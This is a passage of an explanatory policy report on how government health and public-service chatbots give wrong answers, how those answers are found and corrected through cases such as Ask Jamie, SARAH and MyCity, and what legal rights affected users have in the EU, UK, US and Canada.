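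But withdrawing a useful chatbot doesn't give the woman in the village a nurse. Equal rights are a better reason to attach conditions to the chatbot than to deny it to her. The government should tell users how often the chatbot makes mistakes, set a date for reaching the standard it applies elsewhere, and not launch the chatbot in any language in which it does more harm than good. Where meeting the higher standard costs almost nothing, the government should meet it from the start. For example, a fixed message telling a pregnant woman who is bleeding to go to hospital now costs no more in a poor district than in a rich one.

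Much of the disagreement in a given district depends on facts that its health authority could collect. To estimate *r* and *w*, it could ask several hundred women what they did the last time they were worried about their health, and have clinicians judge the advice the women got. To estimate *e*, clinicians who speak each language could grade a random sample of real conversations. To find missed emergencies, staff could phone a random sample of women whose messages the system had treated as routine. Ruling out a rate as high as the one in the PROMPTS example would take about 3,000 calls with no missed emergencies.

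The value of *h* is partly a moral judgment, but following up people who received wrong answers would show how many acted on them and what happened next. The authority could also introduce the chatbot at randomly chosen clinics, as Vatsa and colleagues did, in a trial big enough to show whether more women with danger signs reach care. If more do, and no language group fares worse, the district has a strong case for using a chatbot that a better-staffed district would reject. The trial should also count nursing posts, because if these disappear faster where the chatbot operates, it is adding to the staff shortage that was supposed to justify tolerating its errors.

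## How are wrong answers found and corrected?

Any health authority that runs a chatbot has to keep looking for wrong answers after launch. Even a chatbot that passed every test before launch may start giving a new wrong answer after someone edits a page it draws on or the supplier updates the model.

### The life of one error

Suppose a mother who has never had a hepatitis B test asks about the vaccine. The chatbot retrieves the passage about delaying the first dose but misses the rule that babies whose mothers' hepatitis B status is unknown should get it within 12 hours of birth. It tells her that her baby can wait. The answer reads well and links to a real government page, so she has no reason to doubt it.

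A midwife may notice a chatbot's wrong answer when a mother declines an injection and explains why. The midwife then needs somewhere to report the answer. Her report should include the exact wording and when it was given, because the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day.

A clinician grades the report by how badly the answer could hurt someone, how many people probably received it and whether there is still time to undo the damage. An authority might use a scale like this invented one:

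| Grade | Example | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Advice to delay a dose that is due within 12 hours | Within an hour, a fixed message replaces generated answers on the topic |
| Serious | The wrong interval between two later doses | Staff correct or block the answer the same day |
| Minor | A clinic's old opening hours | Staff correct the page within a week |

For a critical error, the fixed message appears before anyone knows the cause. Engineers then look at the record of the conversation. If the passage about unknown status is missing, retrieval failed. If the model received the passage but did not use it, the fault is in the model or the system prompt. If the official page was wrong, the clinic's leaflets may be wrong too.

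Repeating the question once is a poor way to check a reported error. If the error appears in 6% of replies, a single retry will miss it 94% of the time, and ten retries will all miss it more than half the time (0.94^10 ≈ 0.54). An engineer who repeats the question twice and closes the report as "could not reproduce" may well leave the fault in place.

The repair here is to keep the two passages together, but changing how the software splits documents can alter answers on any other topic. Staff therefore need to rerun all their old test questions and try several wordings of the one that failed. The documentation for *govuk chat evaluation* describes tasks that generate responses from GOV.UK Chat for this kind of repeated testing.

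### Telling the people who were misled

The repair protects the next mother who asks. The first one still believes that her baby can wait.

Staff can contact her if she used a service that has her phone number, as Kenya's PROMPTS does, but not if she used an anonymous website. If the operator also deleted the conversations, it may not know how many people received the wrong answer. Privacy and correction conflict because the records that would let staff find her could also expose her. For people who ask about abortion or drugs, the risk of keeping every conversation for years would outweigh the benefit of being able to correct a wrong answer.

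Some designs reduce the conflict between protecting users' privacy and telling them about wrong answers. The chatbot could offer to take a phone number when its advice must be followed by a deadline, and the operator could store the number separately and delete it after a month. An app could keep a user's past answers on her phone and compare them with a published list of corrections, so that the authority never learns who asked what. This wouldn't help someone who used a library computer. The authority could reach that person only through public notices on the chatbot's opening screen and in clinics.

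A useful notice tells people what to do now, for example "If we told you that your newborn could wait for the hepatitis B vaccine and you have not been tested, call this number today." "We have updated our vaccine information" gives the mother no reason to act. The notice also has to go out fast, since a correction sent the next morning would arrive after the 12-hour limit for the vaccine.

### Ask Jamie: switched off at one ministry

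On 4 October 2021, Singapore's health ministry disabled the Ask Jamie chatbot on its website. When a user asked what to do about a daughter with COVID-19, the chatbot had recommended condoms or abstinence during a female partner's pregnancy. When asked where to get a rapid test, it had explained where to get the polio vaccine (Malay Mail, 2021). A website visitor had found the fault and posted about it on Reddit, where the post received about 3,200 upvotes (How, 2021, *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions*).

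The ministry called the replies "misaligned", promised a thorough check of the system and sent people to the government's COVID-19 website. It acted soon after the screenshots spread, but it did not say how long the chatbot had been giving such replies or why. Ask Jamie stayed live on other agencies' websites. Leaving it up was defensible because each agency had its own version, but a fault in the shared software could have affected them all.

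The advice about condoms was probably a sound answer to some other question, perhaps one about Zika, a virus that spreads through sex and can harm a fetus. If so, the software had failed to match the question to the right reply. Staff had to write 10 to 15 versions of each question by hand for the older government chatbots, according to Hirdaramani, in *Is it time to say goodbye to ‘Ask Jamie’?*

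Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, later began moving all its chatbots to language models. Its product manager attributed the speed of the change to demand after ChatGPT's launch, and did not link it to the health ministry's failure. GovTech planned to score answers to help find inaccurate ones, and to group unanswered questions so that agencies could see what information was missing. On the current platform, agencies can override a generated answer with one they have written, according to GovTech's *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)*. This lets them quickly stop a dangerous reply while engineers look for the cause.

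### SARAH: left running, then withdrawn

On 2 April 2024, WHO introduced SARAH, a chatbot with a human-like face that gave advice on healthy living in eight languages. Within about two weeks, a Bloomberg reporter had found errors. SARAH told her that the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was still in trials, although American regulators had approved it in January 2023. Nix (2024), in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information*, reports that the training data for SARAH's underlying model, GPT-3.5, ended in September 2021.

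Politico's *The WHO's broken bot* (2024) described worse failures. When reporters mentioned chest pain, SARAH offered to find local doctors, then went back to the benefits of quitting tobacco. It tended to answer questions about suicide with the number of an American helpline, which is little use in most countries. Health Action International, a Dutch advocacy group, asked WHO to take SARAH down. WHO kept the chatbot running and replied that it welcomed all feedback.

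WHO does seem to have changed the model. Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues list it as GPT-4o mini in *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines* (2025). They asked SARAH and two other chatbots 12 common questions about quitting smoking and checked the replies against American guidelines and good counselling practice. SARAH met 72% of the criteria, compared with 48% for a general-purpose chatbot without special instructions or documents. The researchers asked each question only once, so the study can't show how consistent SARAH had become.

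*AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* (van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) examined SARAH in early 2025, when it was still available. The paper found a general feedback survey, but no clear process for reporting a harmful answer and no evidence that anyone was actively monitoring the chatbot. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, SARAH advised them to seek clinical help but did not name a service to contact. WHO may have removed the unhelpful American helpline number in response to the criticism without adding another, or the two sets of testers may simply have seen different replies, since SARAH's answers varied.

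WHO's web page for S.A.R.A.H now describes the chatbot as "not currently in active public deployment" and gives no date or reason for its withdrawal. Visits were anonymous, so WHO could not have contacted anyone who had received a wrong answer.

### MyCity: twenty-two months after the first report

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules, not health. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup and THE CITY found that it told employers they could take workers' tips, shops that they could refuse cash and landlords that they could reject tenants with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, though there are rare exceptions for rejecting tenants with vouchers.

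*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city left the chatbot on its official website. Mayor Eric Adams said his staff would fix the problems. They first added a more prominent warning against using the replies as legal or professional advice. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reported that the chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

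Staff later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025, the city expanded it to cover general government services. When auditors tested it that year, it refused to say how to dispose of business waste, then gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. It also gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered when they changed the last words to "5 year old kid". The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) warns that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

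The city took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report. Its wrong answers were only part of the reason. A member of the new mayor's transition team had read the coverage and suggested removing the chatbot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

The same problems can arise with health chatbots. The city's name made bad advice credible, and the warning did not correct any of it. The person who asked was often not the one at risk. An employer's question could lead to a waiter losing his tips, much as a parent's question can lead to a baby being harmed. An employer can repay tips, but the harm from a wrong dose may be irreversible, so a delay of twenty-two months would be indefensible for a chatbot that gave out wrong doses.

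### How much must staff read?

If a health chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, each to a different person, and 0.5% of them contain a serious error, it misleads 50 people a day. If staff read 200 of these answers at random, the probability that they read at least one that contains an error is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 50 are wrong, staff who read a random 200 would see one error on average and miss the other 49. If all 50 have the same cause, finding one may be enough to fix them all. A rarer error can last much longer. If the chatbot gives one particular dangerous answer once a day, staff would have a 2% chance of catching it each day. They would need 50 days on average, and by then it would have misled about 50 people.

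Searching by topic finds errors more reliably than random sampling because errors cluster. Suppose 500 of the day's questions are about vaccines for newborns, and the answers to them contain 40 of the day's 50 errors. At that 8% error rate, reading 40 of those answers gives a 96% chance of finding an error (1 − 0.92^40). Staff could spend the rest of their time on 160 random answers, which would still have a 55% chance of including an error.

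Staff can focus their checks on topics where mistakes do the most harm, such as doses, pregnancy and chest pain, and on topics where a page or model has just changed. They also need to read some answers at random to find problems nobody anticipated, and they can estimate the overall error rate only from a random sample.

### Who is likely to notice?

| Means of discovery | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
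| --- | --- | --- |
| User reports | Absurd replies and refusals | Wrong answers that sound right |
| Log review | Common errors, and errors on topics staff choose | Rare errors and deleted conversations |
| Automated checks | Old errors that return, and sudden changes | Faithful summaries of a wrong page |
| Incident reports to medical regulators | Serious injuries that someone connects to a device | Chatbots outside device law |
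| Journalists and outside researchers | Errors the operator has missed or played down | Questions they do not think to ask |

User reports are least reliable for catching the errors people are most likely to act on. When Ask Jamie answered a question about COVID-19 with a reply about condoms, the user could see at once that it was wrong. A shop owner who read the wrong answer that he could refuse cash would have had no obvious reason to doubt it, and might have given the reply a thumbs up.

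Few users vote on a chatbot's answers. In July and August 2025, users asked MyCity's chatbot more than 2,200 questions and left 70 votes, 50 of them negative. The city divided the negative votes by all responses and reported about 2% dissatisfaction. The New York City Comptroller divided them by the total number of votes and reported 71%. Neither figure is an error rate, because most users did not vote and those who did were probably not typical. If users of the chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day voted at the same rate, staff would receive roughly 230 negative votes a day. The 50 people who were seriously misled would cast only one or two votes between them, and those might not be negative.

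Log review can catch these errors if the reviewers know the right answer. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that the team scored 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from its web pilot. But reviewers who read conversations one at a time will not see that the chatbot gives different answers to the same question. New York's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, although auditors found them by asking the same question twice. Grouping similar questions from different users would have revealed the problem.

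The people who run a chatbot also have reason to judge its accuracy leniently. New York's technology office reported accuracy above 95%. Auditors recalculated the rate from the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also objected that the office's rate left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement". The office disputed the audit and said it already ran adversarial tests, supplying a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence.

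Automated checks can cover every answer. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat's live monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for a human to review. The usefulness of these flags depends on the accuracy of the program that raises them, and UKHSA's automated judge was unreliable at assessing factual consistency. Automation is more dependable for narrow checks, such as whether a link still works or whether the refusal rate has doubled overnight.

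Medical regulators receive reports of serious incidents from device manufacturers, and they may be the only ones who can see a pattern across several hospitals. But van Kolfschooten and colleagues note that SARAH was not subject to medical device rules, and a British chatbot that only directs people to services may not be either. Reporting also depends on someone connecting the injury to the conversation. A baby who catches hepatitis B at birth may have no symptoms for years, and by then nobody is likely to remember what a chatbot said.

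Journalists exposed wrong answers from SARAH and MyCity, and Gounder tested America.gov's health answers within a day of its launch. Outsiders can publish what an operator would rather not disclose, but they can't see the logs, so they rarely know how many people an error reached. Researchers are also often slow. The review of SARAH appeared in November 2025, more than six months after the research for the review. Ready-made tests could speed them up. The ODI has released the code and data for CitizenQuery-UK and plans to refresh the questions so that people can keep monitoring models' answers about British public services.

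### Silent changes and a public log

When an operator fixes a chatbot without telling the public, earlier users are left with the wrong answer and outsiders find it harder to check the chatbot. After The Markup's first report, a lawyer posted MyCity's answer to a question about withholding rent. Reporters then asked the same question twice, and both replies differed sharply from the lawyer's. They could not tell whether the city had changed something or the model had just varied its wording. It was similarly unclear why America.gov's answers about elections had changed.

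A public log of corrections would record what the chatbot told people and between which dates, what the right answer was, roughly how many people were affected, which layer failed and what a misled person should do. The mother could find the answer she was given in it even if the authority had deleted her conversation. If she later sought compensation, the log might also help her show what the chatbot had been telling people at the time. Another health authority with the same supplier could test its own chatbot for the same fault.

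Existing public records of chatbot errors are likely to be incomplete, because outsiders compile them mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database's entry on SARAH, *Incident 685*, relies on a single article. The OECD's entry on Ask Jamie, *Singapore Health Ministry Disables Chatbot After Misleading COVID-19 Advice* (2021), is in a similar monitor that collects news reports automatically. An error that no journalist writes about will probably not appear in either.

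Operators may object that a log would help people misuse the system. If an entry explained that the chatbot disclosed lethal drug doses to anyone who claimed to be a nurse, some readers would try the same trick on it or other chatbots. That is a good reason to fix the fault and warn other operators privately before publishing the entry, and to leave out the exact wording of the trick, as software companies commonly do with security flaws. It does not justify hiding ordinary errors, such as a wrong vaccine interval, because knowing about them would not help anyone attack a chatbot.

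The log also needs to stay out of the chatbot's source corpus. Otherwise the chatbot might retrieve an old mistake from the log and repeat it as advice.

An agency that publishes an honest log of errors looks worse than one that publishes nothing, so staff could grade errors as minor or avoid looking for them. A law requiring every agency to publish a log would reduce this disadvantage, provided that someone outside the agency checks a sample of the grades. New York's council passed a law in 2025 that requires an independent office to assess the city's algorithms and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026 and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six staff, but in July there was still no sign of it, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

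## What rights does a person have when an answer affects their care?

The mother can learn from a public log of errors that the chatbot misled her about the hepatitis B vaccine. Whether she can demand anything more depends on where she lives and whether the law treats the chatbot's answer as a decision. Lawmakers wrote many of the relevant rules for officials who grant or refuse requests, but a chatbot that answers questions usually does neither.

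### To know that it is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly cover chatbots in public services and healthcare, though they do not bind courts. A health ministry that builds its own chatbot and offers it under its own name counts as the provider, so it must meet this duty.

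The notice has to appear by the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission thinks a system that gives health advice will probably need to remind users during the conversation. The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. Under the guidelines, a provider can't rely on this exception if the chatbot is open to the general public, including children and older people.

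The duty does not cover scripted menus of the kind many health authorities used during the pandemic, because they are not AI systems under the Act. It also does not cover replies that a model drafts and a nurse properly reviews and sends herself. Users cannot learn from the notice whether the answer is right or which guidance it follows.

If there is no notice, anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not guarantee the person a ruling or compensation. In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that several countries had not yet appointed authorities.

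The United States has no general federal equivalent. Since 2025, California has required hospitals and clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. The law does not cover federal websites.

### To keep a health question private

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or a public health task set out in law. The EU's Court of Justice reads "health data" broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription and may be for somebody else. On that reasoning, a question about gonorrhoea is probably health data whenever the operator can link it to a person, even if that person asked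 on someone else's behalf.

A person can ask for a copy of their data and claim compensation if it is used unlawfully. Their right to have it erased is weaker against a health authority than against a shop, because the GDPR makes an exception for data needed for public health. British law is still similar. In February 2026 the British data protection regulator, the ICO, confirmed in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) that organisations would need a procedure for data protection complaints from 19 June.

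Protection under American health privacy law depends on who holds the information. The federal law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. Medicare counts as an insurer, so a patient who types "I have HIV" into a Medicare chatbot should have HIPAA's protection, but probably not if she types it into a general government information site. The protection is limited even on a hospital's public pages. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down government guidance that had protected the combination of a visitor's internet address and a visit to a page about a particular condition.

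The Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies, but it mainly covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. A log that staff search only by date may fall outside it. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a visa has no claim under it. With so little legal protection, an American user depends heavily on promises such as those in America.gov's privacy notice, which a later administration could rewrite.

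In Canada, the federal Privacy Act covers federal bodies, while provincial laws cover most health services. New Brunswick's health privacy law applies to Horizon and Vitalité, the two networks that offer Seamless Answers.

### To equal treatment

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A health authority that has never tested its chatbot on disabled users or speakers of other languages would be in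 a similar position.

The duty requires the authority to investigate and think, but doesn't guarantee an equal result. A breach doesn't entitle the patient to damages, so she has to ask a court to review the authority's conduct. Other parts of the Act give her a personal claim, for example if the authority fails to make a reasonable adjustment for her disability. Language is not itself a protected characteristic, but a Bengali speaker could argue that a chatbot that works badly in Bengali puts people of her national origin at a disadvantage.

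Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money or that federal agencies run. National origin has long been the basis for language rights in American law. The 2024 regulations under section 1557 required a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text. A translator can't review Spanish answers that a chatbot generates in seconds, so an operator would need reviewed, fixed answers for critical topics or a human interpreter. Successive administrations rewrote the regulations in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so the translation requirement is less secure than the statute.

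In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the US Supreme Court ruled that people cannot recover damages for emotional distress under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. A deaf patient who was frightened and humiliated by a chatbot but lost no money could therefore prove discrimination and receive almost nothing.

Under Canada's constitution, the effects of a public service can violate equality rights. In *Eldridge* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada held that British Columbia had violated deaf patients' equality rights by not providing sign language interpreters when patients needed them to communicate effectively with hospital staff. Disabled patients could make the same argument if a health authority replaced its telephone line with a chatbot that some of them couldn't use. New Brunswick residents also have a constitutional right to government services in English or French,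 but not in other languages such as Arabic or Punjabi.

In all these countries, getting evidence is a major obstacle. If a chatbot misses more emergencies in one language than in another, a user can't see the disparity because she sees only her own answer. The authority may be the only body with the records that would reveal it, and even the authority may not know if it never records users' languages.

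### To a human and an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions to this right are narrower for health data. In most cases where an exception applies, the person can still insist on human review.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice interpreted the word "decision" broadly. A German company calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that a score was itself a decision if the banks drew strongly on it, rejecting the company's argument that it decided nothing. A patient who stayed at home because of a chatbot's advice could argue that the advice was a decision in the same sense, since she drew strongly on it. The analogy is imperfect because she was deciding for herself, while the banks were deciding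 about other people.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the main ones, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The proposed GDPR changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

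Britain moved away from the EU text on 5 February 2026, when it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new articles generally allow automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place. Health services gain less freedom than other organisations. Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* notes that the restriction still applies to significant decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes health data.

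The British rules cover only decisions made entirely by a machine, so the difference between the two descriptions of the NHS App's triage tool matters here too. If a clinician reads each summary and decides, the rules do not apply, provided the clinician's involvement is meaningful. If the tool sends a patient to a pharmacy on its own, the patient has a good argument that it has made a significant decision about her care. She would then be entitled to an explanation, a chance to challenge the decision and a human who can change it.

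Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but only for "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples close to what health chatbots do.

| What the system does | High-risk under the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluates whether a person is eligible for a healthcare service | Yes |
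| Invites people to a screening after checking whether they qualify | Yes |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's application for care | Yes |
| Judges how urgent a mental health crisis is from a chat | Yes |
| Identifies people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | No |
| Matches people to support services and fills in their forms, using anonymised data | No |
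| Books medical appointments | No |

A chatbot that advises the official is high-risk because the official's decision depends on its answer. The draft guidelines have no example of a chatbot that gives the same advice to the patient. If it only recites the rules, it would probably not be high-risk. If it asks for her age, income and diagnosis and then tells her that she doesn't qualify, it looks much more like an evaluation, which the draft treats as high-risk even if nobody later uses it to grant or refuse anything. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish final guidelines, so it can still add such an example.

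If the chatbot tells a woman that she doesn't qualify and she never applies, she would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, even if the chatbot were classed as high-risk. Article 86 requires "a decision which is taken by the deployer", meaning the body that uses the system, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The health authority has taken no decision in this case, because the woman herself decided not to apply, on the authority's advice.

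Article 86 has two more gaps. It has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk only start on 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the article before then. It also doesn't mention systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices. The draft guidelines suggest that a triage chatbot belongs in that category if it meets the conditions for high-risk medical devices, so its users might have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

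The distinction between informing and deciding made sense when information came in leaflets. A leaflet lists the conditions for free treatment and leaves the reader to apply them, whereas a chatbot applies them for her and gives her the result. If the answer is no, she has much the same reason to give up as someone who receives a refusal letter, but the letter would have explained how to appeal. A legislature could address this by making the right depend on the effect of an answer. For example, it could require any official system that tells a person she doesn't qualify or doesn't need care to offer a human review and a dated copy of the answer with its sources.

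### Can a person hold the state to its chatbot's word?

American courts have seldom held the government to an official's mistaken advice. In 1945, local agents of a government crop insurer told the Merrill brothers, farmers in Idaho, that their whole wheat crop qualified for insurance. Most of the crop was reseeded wheat, which a published regulation excluded. Drought destroyed the crop. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the insurer owed nothing for the reseeded wheat, because everyone who deals with the government is presumed to know its published rules. Justice Jackson, dissenting, called it absurd to suppose that farmers read the Federal Register.

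The error in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) is closer to one a chatbot might make. A Social Security official wrongly told Ann Hansen that she was not eligible for a benefit, so she left without filing the written application that the law required. When she applied about a year later, she received back payments for the previous 12 months, the most the law allowed. If she had applied on the day she first asked, she could have been paid for earlier months too, but the Supreme Court refused to order those payments.

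Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date rule and form. He took extra work as a school bus driver, exceeded the current limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that wrong advice can't entitle anyone to Treasury money that no statute authorises, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. The Court did not rule out every claim based on official misconduct. A chatbot that retrieves a withdrawn page would give the same out-of-date advice to everyone who asked.

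Congress can soften these rules. After *Hansen*, it changed the Social Security Act so that a person who fails to apply because of official misinformation can receive benefits as if she had applied on the day she got the wrong answer. But the law refers to misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration. A chatbot is neither, so an applicant might have to show that an employee's mistake caused its answer.

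English law gives more protection to people who receive a promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had told a severely disabled woman that she could live in an NHS facility for as long as she chose, then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power. To rely on this doctrine, known as legitimate expectation, a person normally needs a clear promise without relevant qualifications, and the authority must have had the power to make it. Courts also weigh the person's expectation against the public interest in changing course. The authority in *Coughlan* made its promise deliberately to a handful of people, and a judge may hesitate to treat a sentence that a model generated for a single user as a promise.

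EU law has a similar principle, which protects people who receive precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source. However, an assurance cannot override a clear rule of EU law. The consistency requirement is hard to meet with a chatbot, which may give different answers to the same question. The principle applies only where EU law does, and member states mostly decide for themselves which treatments they fund.

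The best-known chatbot case involves a private company, Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give refunds after travel. The airline refused his claim and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

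In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's inaccurate answer and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on it. It also found that he did not have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

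The decision does not bind other courts, and a patient who sued a ministry would face extra obstacles. Canadian courts protect legitimate expectations about procedure but not about results, and they won't enforce a promise that contradicts a statute. Still, the tribunal's reasoning about websites fits a health authority well. It found that an airline's customer need not cross-check what the chatbot says, and it is hard to see why a patient using a government health chatbot should have to.

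In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined automated government advice tools such as the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and Emma, the immigration service's chatbot. They found that these tools often present complicated or unsettled law as if it were simple, a practice they call "simplexity". The answer may favour the government or the user, but it conceals that another reading exists. Wealthy taxpayers have advisers who know the other reading, while people without advisers depend on the tool and bear the loss if it is wrong. A flat answer of "not covered" hides the same kind of uncertainty in health coverage rules, where terms such as "medically necessary" are open to argument.

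The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, drew on their research for its Recommendation 2022-3. The recommendation advises agencies to explain the limits of automated advice, give users a way to contact a human and let them keep a record of the exchange. It also advises agencies to consider whether to protect people who rely on the tool in good faith from penalties, and to tell users what they decide. The recommendation does not bind agencies, and protection from penalties wouldn't necessarily help patients, whose loss is usually care or money they never received.

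### One wrong answer in two countries

Suppose Medicare refuses to pay for a 70-year-old woman's treatment. The denial letter gives her 120 days to appeal. She asks an official chatbot, which tells her that Medicare never covers this treatment, so she doesn't appeal. On day 150, her doctor tells her that Medicare does cover it.

Suppose a woman in England needs constant nursing after a stroke. Her local NHS board refuses her NHS continuing healthcare, which pays the full cost of care for some people with serious long-term needs. She has six months to ask for a review. The chatbot tells her that the scheme excludes stroke patients. She learns that this is false a month after the deadline.

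| Route | Medicare patient | NHS patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late appeal | Possible if she shows "good cause" | The board can accept a late request and should consider her reasons |
| Holding the authority to the answer | Almost certain to fail | Little use, because the chatbot promised her nothing |
| Compensation | Federal law blocks most claims for misinformation | Possible if the delay injured her, harder if she only lost money |
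| Complaint | Medicare's ombudsman or her member of Congress | The NHS, then the health service ombudsman, who can recommend payment |

The late appeal is the American patient's best chance. One of the examples Medicare's rules give of good cause for appealing late is that the contractor handling the claim gave the patient wrong information about when and how to appeal. Her chatbot was wrong about coverage, so she has to argue that the two mistakes are alike. The contractor may reply that the refusal letter stated the correct deadline. If it won't accept the appeal, *Hansen* is an obstacle to any claim that the chatbot's answer suspended the deadline. She can't easily sue for negligence either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many claims against the government, excludes those arising from misrepresentation.

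The English patient can't use legitimate expectation in the ordinary way, because it protects people who were wrongly told "yes", and she was told "no". She can argue instead that the board would act unfairly by enforcing a deadline she missed because of official advice. She would have to go to court promptly, and no later than three months after the board refused to extend the deadline.

She may also have a claim in negligence if the delay harmed her health. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital owed him a duty not to give misleading information that could foreseeably cause physical injury, and that this duty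 applied even though the receptionist had no medical training. Darnley had already registered as a patient, so a court might not extend the duty to everyone who opens a public website. It would be easier to extend it to a triage tool inside the NHS App, whose users have signed in to ask for care.

For most patients in England, the ombudsman is a more realistic option than a court. Complaining is free, and the ombudsman can recommend that the NHS put a patient back in the position they would have been in if the mistake had not happened. The NHS does not have to comply, though it usually does.

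Both women first have to prove what the chatbot told them. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a patient without one may find that the operator has deleted the conversation. The chatbot should therefore let her save a dated copy on her own phone.

### What a disclaimer can do

Most official chatbots warn users that answers may be wrong. A prominent warning weakens a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires reasonable reliance, because it makes relying on the answer look less reasonable. It also weakens a claim of legitimate expectation, because it makes a "clear and unqualified" promise harder to find. In the United States a warning adds less, because *Merrill* and *Richmond* already protect the government from most claims.

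British legislation on unfair terms and notices, which also covers public authorities, doesn't allow a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. A notice can exclude liability for other losses only if that is reasonable or fair. A warning doesn't release an authority from equality or data protection law either. If an authority knows its chatbot misses emergencies in one language, it can't remedy the discrimination by warning speakers of that language to be careful.

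The moral objection is that a state can't fairly invite people to rely on a service and then disown the answers they get. A patient who relied on a chatbot bearing a health authority's name can reasonably ask where else she should have checked, especially if the authority closed telephone lines because the chatbot reduced demand. A warning to check elsewhere is also least useful to people who can't, such as those who read poorly or have no doctor.

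Governments have a serious argument against being bound by a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court feared that if wrong advice bound the government, agencies would give less advice and everyone would be worse off. Chatbots add a fairness problem because their answers vary. If two patients ask whether they qualify for a benefit and the chatbot wrongly says yes to one of them, paying only her would give her, by chance, a benefit that the legislature never approved.

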